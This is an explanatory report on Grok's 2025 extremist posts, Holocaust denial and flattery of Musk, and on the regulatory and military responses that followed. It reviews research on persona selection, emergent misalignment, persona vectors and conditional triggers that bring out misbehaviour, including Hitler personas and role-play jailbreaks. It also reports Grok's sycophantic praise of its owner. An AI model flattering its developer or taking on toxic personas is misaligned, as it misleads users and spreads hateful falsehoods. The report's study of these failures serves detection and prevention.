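A replay needs the old prompt. Kröger and Barkett tested a method that needs only the answers, and so could in principle reveal a change that a company hasn't published. The tester asks a chatbot the same few questions many times, and repeats this later. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each batch, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the batches at random, many times over, and measures the similarity again after each shuffle:

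p = (shuffles that leave the batches no more alike than the real ones) / (all shuffles)

If nothing has changed, the real batches should look much like the shuffled ones. A p below 0.05 means that fewer than one shuffle in twenty separated the batches as much as the original grouping by time did, and the tester concludes that something has changed.

To try the test on Grok 4, Kröger and Barkett rewrote xAI's prompt to favor a conservative Christian worldview. They made 50 comparisons, 37 between the original and rewritten prompts and 13 between identical prompts, and the test was right every time. This was a fairly easy case because the rewrite added religious or conservative language to several lines.

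If someone had been running this test on the reply bot in early July, it might have shown whether Grok's answers shifted on July 4, July 6 or some other day, regardless of the dates on GitHub. But it would also have raised false alarms. Earlier work on the method found that even typing errors in a prompt can trigger it, and the reply bot's answers also change with the day's posts and news. After an alarm, a tester would still have to read the answers to find out whether the change mattered, and couldn't tell from them whether a new prompt, new searches or new weights had caused it.

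The company has since retired Grok 3 and Grok 4, so outsiders can no longer rerun the Times's questions on the original models or test them with the eleven old lines and the hostile threads that the Times left out of its experiment.

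## Official responses and repeated failures, July 2025 to December 2026

Regulators and prosecutors can demand a company's internal records, which outside researchers can't. Turkey, Poland, the European Commission and French prosecutors took up Grok's posts after July 2025. By December 2026 none had published an account of what caused the posts. US agencies meanwhile bought access to Grok, and the bot failed in public again that November.

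### Turkey's two orders

On July 9, 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, but not the bot itself, after the authorities said it had insulted President Erdoğan, modern Turkey's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values (Reuters, *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values*, 2025). The cyber law expert Yaman Akdeniz put the number of blocked posts at about 50 (Global Voices, *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*, 2025).

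In September, EngelliWeb, a Turkish project that tracks internet bans, reported a much broader court order blocking the whole @grok account on grounds of national security and public order. *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported that nobody yet knew which court had ruled and that the account was still reachable from Turkey. It is unclear whether Turkey ever enforced the order.

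Turkey often blocks news sites and social networks, so these orders are weak evidence of how serious Grok's failure was. Blocking a post only hides it from readers in one country, without changing the instructions or the model that produced it.

### Poland's complaint and the EU investigation

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, wrote to the European Commission on the day of the first Turkish order. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that he asked for an investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual global revenue, according to Euronews (2025).

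The Commission called in xAI's representatives for a technical meeting the following week, Kolodny reported in *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*. On September 19 it sent X a formal request for information about Grok. Some of the questions concerned the antisemitic posts, according to a Commission press release that IT-Online reprinted.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and giving researchers too little data. The fine did not concern Grok. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, wrongly describes it as a penalty for failing to fight disinformation and hate speech.

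The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok only on January 26, 2026, after users had got it to edit photographs so that real people, including children, appeared undressed. The investigation may also cover Grok's extremist text. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether X assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of illegal content "such as manipulated sexually explicit images". The words "such as" leave room for illegal hate speech but don't commit the Commission to examining it. Even Gawkowski, whose complaint had been about text, responded to the announcement by talking about sexualized images, according to PAP's *Global big techs not exempt from EU digital laws, says Polish minister*.

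For the July posts, the most important issue is whether X had to assess Grok at all. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that Grok was "nowhere" in X's risk reports, as quoted in RTÉ's *EU launches investigation into X's AI tool Grok*. EU officials added that X seemed to regard Grok as a separate entity. X has published three annual reports, and none mentions Grok. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it either way. This seems right for the reply bot at least, since it reads X threads and posts its answers from an X account.

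If the Commission agrees, its finding would apply to hateful text as much as to sexual images. But a risk report might not have prevented the failures of 2025. An annual assessment can identify a general danger, such as a public bot copying the tone of hostile threads, but it can't check a code update that is live for 16 hours. The DSA also requires an assessment before a platform deploys a feature that critically affects its risks, but a few lines added to an existing bot's prompt may not count as a new feature.

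The case was still undecided on December 3, 2026, almost 17 months after Gawkowski's letter. Vergnolle considers it a test of the whole law, because if regulators can't enforce the DSA over child sexual abuse material, they will have a harder time with content whose illegality is disputed. Poland can't easily act alone, since a formal Commission case takes away national regulators' power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected infringements.

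### Holocaust denial and the French criminal case

Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, so French prosecutors don't need the DSA. They had been investigating X over its algorithms since January 2025, and they added Grok to the case that November. On November 17, the bot had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection" against typhus, a false claim that is standard among Holocaust deniers. The Nazis built the gas chambers to murder people, and more than a million people died at the camp.

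Two days later the post was still visible and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Grok later posted that the reply was wrong and had been deleted, but X offered no clarification, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. That Friday, the AP asked Grok about Auschwitz and got answers that appeared accurate.

The AP's check suggests that denial wasn't Grok's usual answer, but a reporter's direct question doesn't reproduce the thread Grok was replying in. Grok had also returned to accurate answers within a week of its Holocaust reply in May, so an accurate answer in a later test can't rule out a recurrence.

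A European Commission spokesperson called the reported output "appalling" (Newman, 2025, *EU looking into X's AI chatbot over 'appalling' Holocaust denial reports*). The Commission asked X for information, and X responded in January 2026, but its answers are not public.

The French case has gone further. Police searched X's Paris offices on February 3, 2026. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on April 20, but neither appeared. In May the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, xAI and two related companies under formal investigation, a step that can lead to a trial but isn't a finding of guilt. If any of them ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor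 opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

In late August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, again called for Musk to face formal investigation, this time in a book. Noude lists denial of crimes against humanity among the suspected offenses, along with others involving sexual images. Musk called the investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025, four months before the post about Auschwitz, so he was not responding to the denial allegation. Prosecutors will have to show that a person or company can be held responsible for a statement written by a language model.

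### US agencies buy Grok

On July 14, 2025, two days after apologizing for Grok's posts about Hitler, xAI announced a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*).

xAI had less success with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. An employee involved in the GSA's talks with xAI told Wired that staff "kept saying, 'Are you sure?'" and that the answer was "we gotta have Grok". The Independent, which retells the Wired report, adds that xAI got into the GSA's government-wide contracting program. But xAI was also supposed to join a partnership through which leading AI companies would give government employees access to their models, and the GSA went ahead without it. The July posts were probably the reason, according to heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic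 tirades cost xAI government contract*, which relies on Wired's account of internal documents.

That exclusion lasted less than three months. On September 25, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that made Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast available to federal agencies for $0.42 per organization until March 2027. Earlier that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren had objected to the Defense Department contract, citing Grok's misinformation and antisemitic posts. Senator Warren's office (2025) also raised concerns about xAI's access to sensitive government data and whether Musk was improperly benefiting from his time in government.

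The military later expanded its use of Grok. It agreed to add the model to GenAI.mil, an internal platform launched in December 2025, and planned to deploy it in early 2026, according to eWeek's *US Department of War Expands GenAI.mil Platform With xAI*. The Defense Department did not announce the military version of Grok until August 31, 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By May 2026, more than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used the platform, according to DW. Asked whether the platform's tools could help with targeting or decisions about force, an official said only that they were certified for controlled unclassified information, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*.

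xAI also signed an agreement in February 2026 for use in classified systems. Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available there, and the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards and might soon have needed a replacement, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). So the department had a reason to want Grok that had little to do with whether xAI had fixed it. Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March that the National Security Agency and the GSA had both raised concerns about the move.

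The July posts are stronger evidence against a military Grok if the model's weights partly caused them. They are weaker evidence if xAI's explanation was right, because a separate product wouldn't run the reply bot's code. But even that explanation should worry a customer, because it means the company changed a live product's instructions without knowing it.

### Did xAI's promised controls hold?

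The Auschwitz post is evidence that the round-the-clock monitoring xAI had promised in May didn't work. The post had a million views, so monitors could have noticed it without reading every reply, yet it stayed up from Monday until at least Wednesday evening.

xAI may not have had enough people. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report on internal documents, according to which Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Keeping just one person on duty at all times takes

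168 hours per week / 40 hours per person = 4.2 people

before vacations or illness. xAI may have employed its monitors separately from this team. If it didn't, it couldn't have kept its promise.

The company has a better record on publishing prompts, and its prompt repository is still listed among Grok's public repositories on GitHub. But the published prompts were already shown to be incomplete in July 2025, and checking them against the live bot would require a log of every prompt and when it went into use.

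xAI's failure to explain Grok's Holocaust denial in November was a step backward, because it had explained the failures of May and July within days. The European Commission may be able to get an explanation. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok, according to CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. If those records include old prompts, they could show the wording of the May 14 edit, whether the "politically incorrect" instruction was live before xAI published it on July 6, and whether anyone changed the prompt shortly before the Holocaust denial.

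### Praise of Musk in November 2025

The same week, users found that Grok praised Musk extravagantly when asked to describe him or compare him with other famous people, for example ranking him as "the world's top human". Musk blamed adversarial prompting, in which users word requests to push a model into a bad answer.

Like his similar explanation in July, this is probably part of the truth. A question that requires picking a winner leaves a chatbot little room for a balanced answer, and users were more likely to share the silliest results. But neither factor explains why the compliments went to the company's owner. Asking the same questions with another well-known executive in Musk's place would show whether the wording produced the lavish praise or exposed an existing bias toward Musk.

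xAI's July instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because Musk doesn't have to have called himself the top human for Grok to do so. The instruction also demanded "independent analysis", but a model has no reliable way to tell whether its high opinion of Musk is independent.

A change in the weights is a more plausible cause here than it was in May or July. xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, after two weeks of quietly testing it on live traffic and using the feedback to adjust its behavior. An early reviewer found it more eager to please. Training that rewards pleasing answers could make a model flatter people in general, and Grok 4 had already tended to defer to Musk without being instructed to. This agreeableness could also have contributed to the Holocaust denial if the user had invited the denial, but it isn't clear whether the reply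 bot was running Grok 4.1 that day.

This evidence is circumstantial, and a new prompt or different search results could also have produced the praise. If the new weights were responsible, xAI could not have fixed the problem by deleting a stray line from the prompt. It could have added another instruction telling Grok not to flatter Musk, or retrained the model.

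## Experiments on how short instructions change a model's persona

xAI blamed the posts of July 8, 2025 on three lines in the reply bot's prompt, about offending people, matching a post's tone and replying like a human. All three concern Grok's manner, but its opinions changed as well. One hypothesis about how language models work would explain this, and researchers have tested parts of it on other companies' models. Many of their experiments change a model's weights, though, and xAI blamed only the prompt, so some of the results don't carry over to Grok.

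### One model, many characters

A language model learns to predict text written by a huge number of different people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this requires with a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David wants. Forum threads pose the same problem, because the next post depends on who is writing it.

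*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values stay the same. A model that infers what kind of person is speaking can therefore better predict that person's next words, even on a new subject.

According to Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, a model learns to simulate many characters in its first round of training. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, but the model can still produce the others. On this view, a system prompt is partly evidence about which character is speaking. People who are proud of offending the politically correct often share other opinions, and some of them are bigots, so an instruction to write like them can bring in opinions that its author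 never mentioned.

A few words can be enough to suggest a whole character to a model. Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the model probably took it from stories about AI taking over the world, where it is a cliché.

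But a change of voice doesn't always bring new opinions. In an exchange reproduced by Migliarini and colleagues, a user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about deadly rains in Nepal into the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words. Grok changed the voice completely but kept the message, including India's offer of help. This user had named the character and supplied the content, whereas the prompt in use on July 8 did neither, so Grok had to supply much more itself.

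### "Not afraid to offend" as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each character after some text has come in:

P(character | text) ∝ P(character) × P(text | character)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results until they add up to 100%.

Suppose a model can speak as a polite assistant, a blunt reviewer who insults bad arguments but not ethnic groups, or a bigoted troll. All the numbers in this example are invented. Post-training has made the assistant by far the most likely, at 98.9%, with 1% for the reviewer and 0.1% for the troll. Then someone adds "not afraid to offend" to the prompt. Say that this phrase turns up in 0.1% of descriptions of polite assistants, 10% of descriptions of blunt reviewers and 20% of descriptions of trolls:

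- Assistant: 0.989 × 0.001 = 0.000989
- Reviewer: 0.010 × 0.10 = 0.001000
- Troll: 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.000200

These add up to 0.002189, so the troll's probability is now 0.0002 / 0.002189, or about 9%. The reviewer, probably the character the line's author wanted, has risen to 46%.

Next, the bot has to reply in a thread full of insults about an ethnic group. Say that 2% of the assistant's conversations look like this, 4% of the reviewer's and 40% of the troll's. The same calculation then gives these results:

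| Character | Neither | Line only | Hostile thread only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite assistant | 98.9% | 45% | 96% | 14% |
| Blunt reviewer | 1% | 46% | 2% | 29% |
| Bigoted troll | 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 57% |

The troll persona is unlikely given only the instruction line or only the thread, but it is the most likely persona given both. The line doesn't mention any ethnic group. A developer who tested it on neutral questions would mostly get the blunt reviewer persona and might be satisfied with the results.

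The result also depends on the starting probabilities, which come from the weights. If post-training had made the troll a hundred times less likely, its probability given both the line and the thread would be about 1% instead of 57%. The same edit could therefore turn one company's chatbot into a troll and barely affect another's. Ian Bicking suspected this when he called it credulous to blame the prompt.

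### How well the arithmetic fits real models

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether sample exchanges can change a model's persona. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model made by Meta, up to 128 exchanges, each asking whether a certain statement was something the model would say. The sample answers fit one of five personas, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in line with that persona.

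When there are only two possibilities, the persona or its absence, Bayes' rule turns into a sum:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log[P(text | persona) / P(text | no persona)]

In the invented example, the line multiplies the odds of the troll against the assistant by 200 and the thread by another 20, raising them from 1:989 to about 4:1. Each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log odds, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve, hardly moving at first, rising steeply around 50% and then levelling off.

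Llama's answers followed such a curve, once the researchers allowed for each further example counting a little less than the one before. They could also shift the curve by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Pushing the activations toward a persona worked like raising that persona's starting odds. The researchers fitted their formula at some strengths of push and used it to predict the results at others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98.

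This could explain how Grok went from partisan answers to praising Hitler within days. If the July 6 edit had already brought it close to the steep part of the curve, a few more lines of instructions would have been enough to cause the change. But the experiment used small models, yes-or-no answers and dozens of examples, and a one-line instruction may work differently from examples. The formula also has to be fitted to many measurements of the same model and persona, so xAI would have needed to study an extremist Grok before it could calculate how close the ordinary one was to the steep part.

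### Emergent misalignment comes from changing the weights

Some observers suspected in July 2025 that xAI had caused the problem through training, because of a strange result from earlier that year. Jan Betley and colleagues had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

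According to the persona hypothesis, training a model on code with hidden security holes makes it more likely to take on malicious characters in general, because a person who slips such holes into someone else's code is probably malicious. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the models grouped insecure code with other harmful material in their training data, including text about Nazis. That may be why Hitler comes up so readily when a chatbot starts giving harmful answers.

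At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the malicious character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The search went as follows:

1. They trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on 6,000 wrong answers in one field, such as health, law or car maintenance.
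2. They asked the original and the retrained models 44 questions that might bring out bad behavior, and recorded which of 2.1 million features had become more active.
3. They took the 1,000 most promising features and turned up each one artificially in the original model.
4. They kept the ten that most strongly produced harmful answers, and found that turning these down made the retrained models behave better.

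Training GPT-4o on wrong answers about cars was enough to make it suggest robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Researchers named the internal feature with the strongest effect on this behavior "toxic persona", and it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up in the original model, which had not been trained on the wrong answers, made that model answer like a comically evil villain.

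Several of the other ten features were related to sarcasm and were especially active in chats where a user had told the assistant to be sarcastic. The toxic persona feature was very active when a user tried to get around the safeguards by assigning the model a character. So ordinary text in the input can activate these features without retraining. But the researchers had to turn the features up artificially to get harmful answers from the original GPT-4o, so a request for sarcasm doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous.

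Other models contain similar features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four models with public weights and got harmful answers up to 62% of the time by turning up a single feature. A search of a million web documents for text related to the features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that training on bad answers strengthens characters the model already had.

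OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some helpful-assistant features had become less active in the misaligned models. Turning them back up repaired the models. But turning the same features down in a healthy model often did little harm, so losing some of its helpful character doesn't necessarily make a model misaligned.

### Do prompts and training change the same thing?

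The strongest reason to apply these findings to prompts comes from Runjin Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers use it to collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and then subtract one average from the other:

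persona vector = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. Moving a model's activations along this direction strengthens or weakens the trait, and measuring how far they already lie along it gives a score for the trait.

Marks and colleagues report that training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can all move a model along the same vectors. They also mention that the "evil" vector breaks down into smaller features, including "insults" and "conspiracy theories". Grok posted both insults and conspiracy theories on July 8. If its activations are organized similarly, an instruction that encourages insults could also make conspiracy theories more likely.

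*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the vectors were present after only 0.22% of the first round of training in OLMo-3, whose developers saved many intermediate versions. Those early vectors still mostly worked on the finished model. Post-training changed how strongly the model showed the traits but did not erase them.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation, arguing that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil character. They made four models harmful in three ways and asked each version 2,000 questions from real chatbot users. Another AI model rated the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil). The researchers also measured how much the original model's representation of each question differed from its representation of the insecure code they used for training.

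| Method | Average harm score | Correlation of harm with distance from the insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| System prompt to act evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

After training, the models gave more harmful answers to questions that resembled the training data than to questions unlike it. Models given the evil prompt showed no such pattern on average. Li and colleagues conclude that training and prompting have fundamentally different effects.

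They go a bit too far. The evil prompt's results varied widely between models, from −0.66 in one to +0.69 in another, and the −0.66 is about the same as that model's result after training. It is also unclear why a prompt that has nothing to do with code should work better on questions that resemble code. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a prompt and training will affect the same questions just because both make a model worse. It also shows that instructions can have a stronger effect than training, although an order to act evil is much blunter than anything in xAI's prompt.

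Examples in the prompt are closer to what happened to Grok, which read other users' hateful posts before replying. Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow examples in a prompt can cause broad misalignment without any training. The eight examples that Li and colleagues used don't test whether narrow examples have this effect, because they were evil answers to general questions. They also weren't posts by other people in a conversation, which a model could read as opinions to discuss instead of a pattern to continue.

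*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes another theory, that harmful training not only promotes a bad character but also damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. If so, that damage can't have occurred when old lines returned to Grok's prompt, because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

### A harmless prompt can expose a flaw in the weights

xAI's statement treated the instructions and the model as separate suspects. Dubiński and colleagues showed how both could be guilty. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations and then asked it ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data.

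The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With just 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of the model's answers to the same questions were misaligned. The prompt contained nothing harmful, but it looked like the code from training. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations still had the same problem.

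The cue can also be a topic unrelated to code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes for other dishes. When a user wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

The researchers also trained models to adopt Hitler's persona under a prompt that made this acceptable, intending to confine the behavior to that prompt. Without that prompt, the models seemed fine in standard tests, but harmless prompts with a similar form could bring the bad behavior back, as could prompts with the opposite meaning.

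If Grok had a flaw like this, deleting the three lines would still have stopped the posts, so xAI could have sincerely but wrongly concluded that the model was not at fault. There is no direct evidence that Grok had such a flaw, though it could have come from the "politically incorrect" statements Musk had collected, if xAI trained Grok on them.

### Edginess and the Assistant

An instruction to be edgy may be especially risky because edginess is so unlike the character that post-training normally produces. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. They used five system prompts and 240 questions for each role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction in which these averages differed most.

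In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was close to the sober extreme. In a similar comparison of 240 traits, the five least like the Assistant for Llama 3.3 were "edgy", "petty", "irreverent", "sarcastic" and "flippant". "Flippant" and "irreverent" were also among the bottom five for Qwen 3, but not for Gemma 2.

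When Lu and colleagues shifted a model's activations slightly away from its usual Assistant character, it took on other roles more fully and was more likely to stop describing itself as an AI. Keeping the activations within their normal range along this direction reduced harmful answers, including those users tried to provoke by assigning the model a different character. They conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its usual character.

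A model can leave the Assistant persona without adopting a Nazi one, and most personas like bards and ghosts are harmless. The conversations that pulled models away from the Assistant in these tests mostly involved emotionally vulnerable users or questions about the model's own nature, unlike the July 8 threads. Grok's default character may also differ from that of the tested models. If xAI's post-training had already made Grok irreverent, one more irreverent line might not have changed it much, but a smaller change would have been enough to reach an extremist persona.

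Instructions may also cause this kind of problem more easily than they prevent it. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found that instructions about persona or format deeply changed the internal processing of 17 models, while safety instructions barely changed it, even though they were detectable in the models' activations. Deeper changes were associated with larger effects on behavior, with a correlation of 0.76. xAI's line about replying like a human is a persona instruction, so a sentence forbidding hate speech might not have fully offset it.

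That finding also has a less worrying explanation. Post-training already makes most models avoid harmful answers, so a safety instruction may have little left to change. Testing safety instructions on a model that has started to misbehave would better show how well they correct it.

### Nobody has published a rerun of July 8

No published experiment appears to have given another company's model both xAI's old instructions and the hostile threads. A researcher could copy the instructions from xAI's statement but would have to reconstruct the threads from screenshots, because X deleted many of the posts. No prompt has been confirmed for May, and Kröger and Barkett give this as their reason for leaving May out of their study of ideological prompts.

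Kröger and Barkett tested Grok 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, they added a sentence or two to the prompt to make the model a believer in a conspiracy theory, such as the unfounded claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign. The prompt also asked the model to let its values subtly guide its answers without mentioning them. The researchers then asked five general political questions, none of them about the theory. For each model, their statistical test, which compares batches of answers, correctly identified whether the prompt had changed in at least 98 of 100 comparisons.

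A short description of a character with one false belief measurably changed what models from two companies other than xAI wrote about other subjects, as the persona hypothesis predicts. But the test detects any consistent difference, even a trivial one, so the answers may not have become more extreme. The experiment with Grok 4 doesn't explain the July outputs either, because it used xAI's published prompt as the neutral version and so couldn't measure the effect of xAI's own instructions.

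Timoneda found a similar spillover in Grok. After a user had revealed their politics, Grok adapted its answers even on issues where the user hadn't expressed a view, such as gun control. None of the other five companies' systems did this, which suggests that a result from ChatGPT or Claude might not hold for Grok. Grok was responding to the user's politics rather than to an instruction about its own character, but in both cases a few cues about someone's politics led to a wider set of opinions.

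Models differ in how easily harmful training data corrupts them. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, the same data affected Gemma much less than Qwen or Llama, and even a tiny version of Llama gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time. If models differ as much in their response to prompts, an experiment repeating the July 8 incident would have to test several of them. If only one competitor were tested and it refused, we would know that the eleven lines don't corrupt every chatbot, but not whether Grok was unusually susceptible.

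### Could these tools have warned xAI?

Hardly any of these methods were available before Grok's extremist outputs. OpenAI published its work on persona features in June 2025, and persona vectors followed at the end of July and *The Assistant Axis* in January 2026. A developer could now use all of them to check a prompt edit before release.

If xAI had a persona vector for hostility, it could run Grok on a few thousand real threads with the old prompt and again with the new one, and measure the activations along that vector at the end of the input, before Grok replies. Higher hostility scores with the new prompt would be a warning, even if every sampled reply looked acceptable. This would help catch rare failures, which checking only the replies can easily miss.

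Wang and colleagues found such an early signal in their training experiments. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their tests of the model's answers still found no misalignment. Those tests detected misalignment only when bad data made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. A useful next experiment would test whether the feature gives equally early warning of a bad prompt.

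Monitoring the model's activations on live traffic would be even better, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing about an edit. It could have detected even an accidental one, like the July 7 update. If hostility scores had jumped across the reply bot's traffic at 11 p.m. Pacific, someone on duty could have investigated hours before the bot praised Hitler.

However, someone has to choose the traits to measure. Wang and colleagues concede that they already knew what misbehavior they were looking for. When they ignored their test questions and ranked features only by how much more active they became on the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. That is encouraging, but a reviewer who didn't know what to look for would have had to pick those four out of the 100.

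A high score might also be what the developer wanted. xAI was trying to make Grok less deferential, so a measure of irreverence should have gone up. In the invented example, the blunt reviewer and the troll would both raise it. A more specific vector might separate them. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that different ways of eliciting a trait bring out different facets, so a vector built from a cartoon villain's answers could easily miss neo-Nazi banter.

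The effects of small changes in wording are even harder to predict. Li and colleagues tested models that training had already made harmful, adding random tokens to the end of eight questions, which hardly changes their meaning. The harm scores for the same question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Neither distance from the training data nor a general "misalignment direction" reliably predicted which additions would make the answers more harmful. A direction that the researchers fitted to each model did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but these fell to between 0.33 and 0.42 when they rephrased the questions instead of adding tokens. Ordinary chatbots' answers probably vary less, but a developer still can't assume that a safe prompt will stay safe after minor rewording.

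The effects of training may be easier to predict in some respects. In the same study, a question's distance from the training data gave a good indication, before any training, of whether the model's answer would go wrong. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activations recorded before training could predict how well a model would behave on particular questions afterward. Both methods needed the harmful training data, though, and a developer who knew the data was harmful wouldn't train on it.

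The choice of test questions also matters. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that a prompt can change which evidence a model relies on, or how it judges a claim, while its benchmark score stays about the same. If xAI had checked only that Grok still answered factual questions correctly, the old lines might have passed. The experiments with fish recipes and Python templates show that a model can seem safe until a question contains the right cue, and on X users supply the cues.

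Simpler tests might have caught both failures without these tools. Asking Grok ordinary questions might have exposed the one in May, and running hostile threads through the complete system might have exposed the one in July. Outsiders can attempt a version of the July test through an API, but only a company with access to the weights can measure what happens inside the model before it answers.

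## What the episodes show about predicting a trained model's behavior

Many commentators took the July posts as evidence about AI in general and not only about xAI. Their argument concerns opacity, the inability to tell, by inspecting a trained model, what it will do or what it is disposed to pursue. It has four steps:

1. People at xAI gave Grok instructions in ordinary sentences.
2. Grok then behaved in ways they didn't want.
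3. They couldn't have read this behavior off the model beforehand.
4. So developers can't verify what more capable systems are disposed to do.

In *MechaHitler*, a video documentary by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Nate Soares says, "We understand the training process, we don't understand what comes out." Soares argues that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone.

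Nobody outside xAI has a confirmed copy of the May sentence. On July 8, a code update brought back old lines rather than adding new ones. xAI called those lines deprecated, so Grok had presumably run on them before. If it had done so without praising Hitler, the same lines had different effects at different times, and xAI's past experience with them would have been misleading. 80,000 Hours instead describes them as a shelved version that xAI never meant to release, in which case xAI may have had no experience of how they worked in public.

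### Did xAI get what it wanted?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about uncontrolled AI since the early 2000s. In a post quoted by thezvi, he wrote that if someone had predicted in 2005 that an AI company could "accidentally" make its system proclaim itself MechaHitler, he would have told them they were being too pessimistic. James Medlock, another X user, replied that this looked like "a case of succeeding at alignment, given Elon's posts". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, so if Medlock is right, the July posts weren't unwanted and don't support the argument from opacity.

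Medlock's reading has decent support. The February edit protected Musk from criticism, the May edit promoted a claim he had been spreading for years, and the July 6 edit followed his complaints about Grok's politics. A commentary published by CBS News calls the July posts an "accidental case study" in how AI systems embed their creators' values. Musk also didn't seem mortified afterward. According to 80,000 Hours, he joined in when X users mourned the rogue bot.

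Yudkowsky thought this was too cynical. The posts made Musk's fight against "woke" AI look bad and alienated powerful people, and X quickly stopped Grok from posting. thezvi agreed, adding that Musk would have prevented the posts if he had known they were coming. Two details make it unlikely that anyone at xAI or X wanted them. The posts appeared the day before xAI launched Grok 4, its biggest product launch until then, and some were obscene remarks about Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive.

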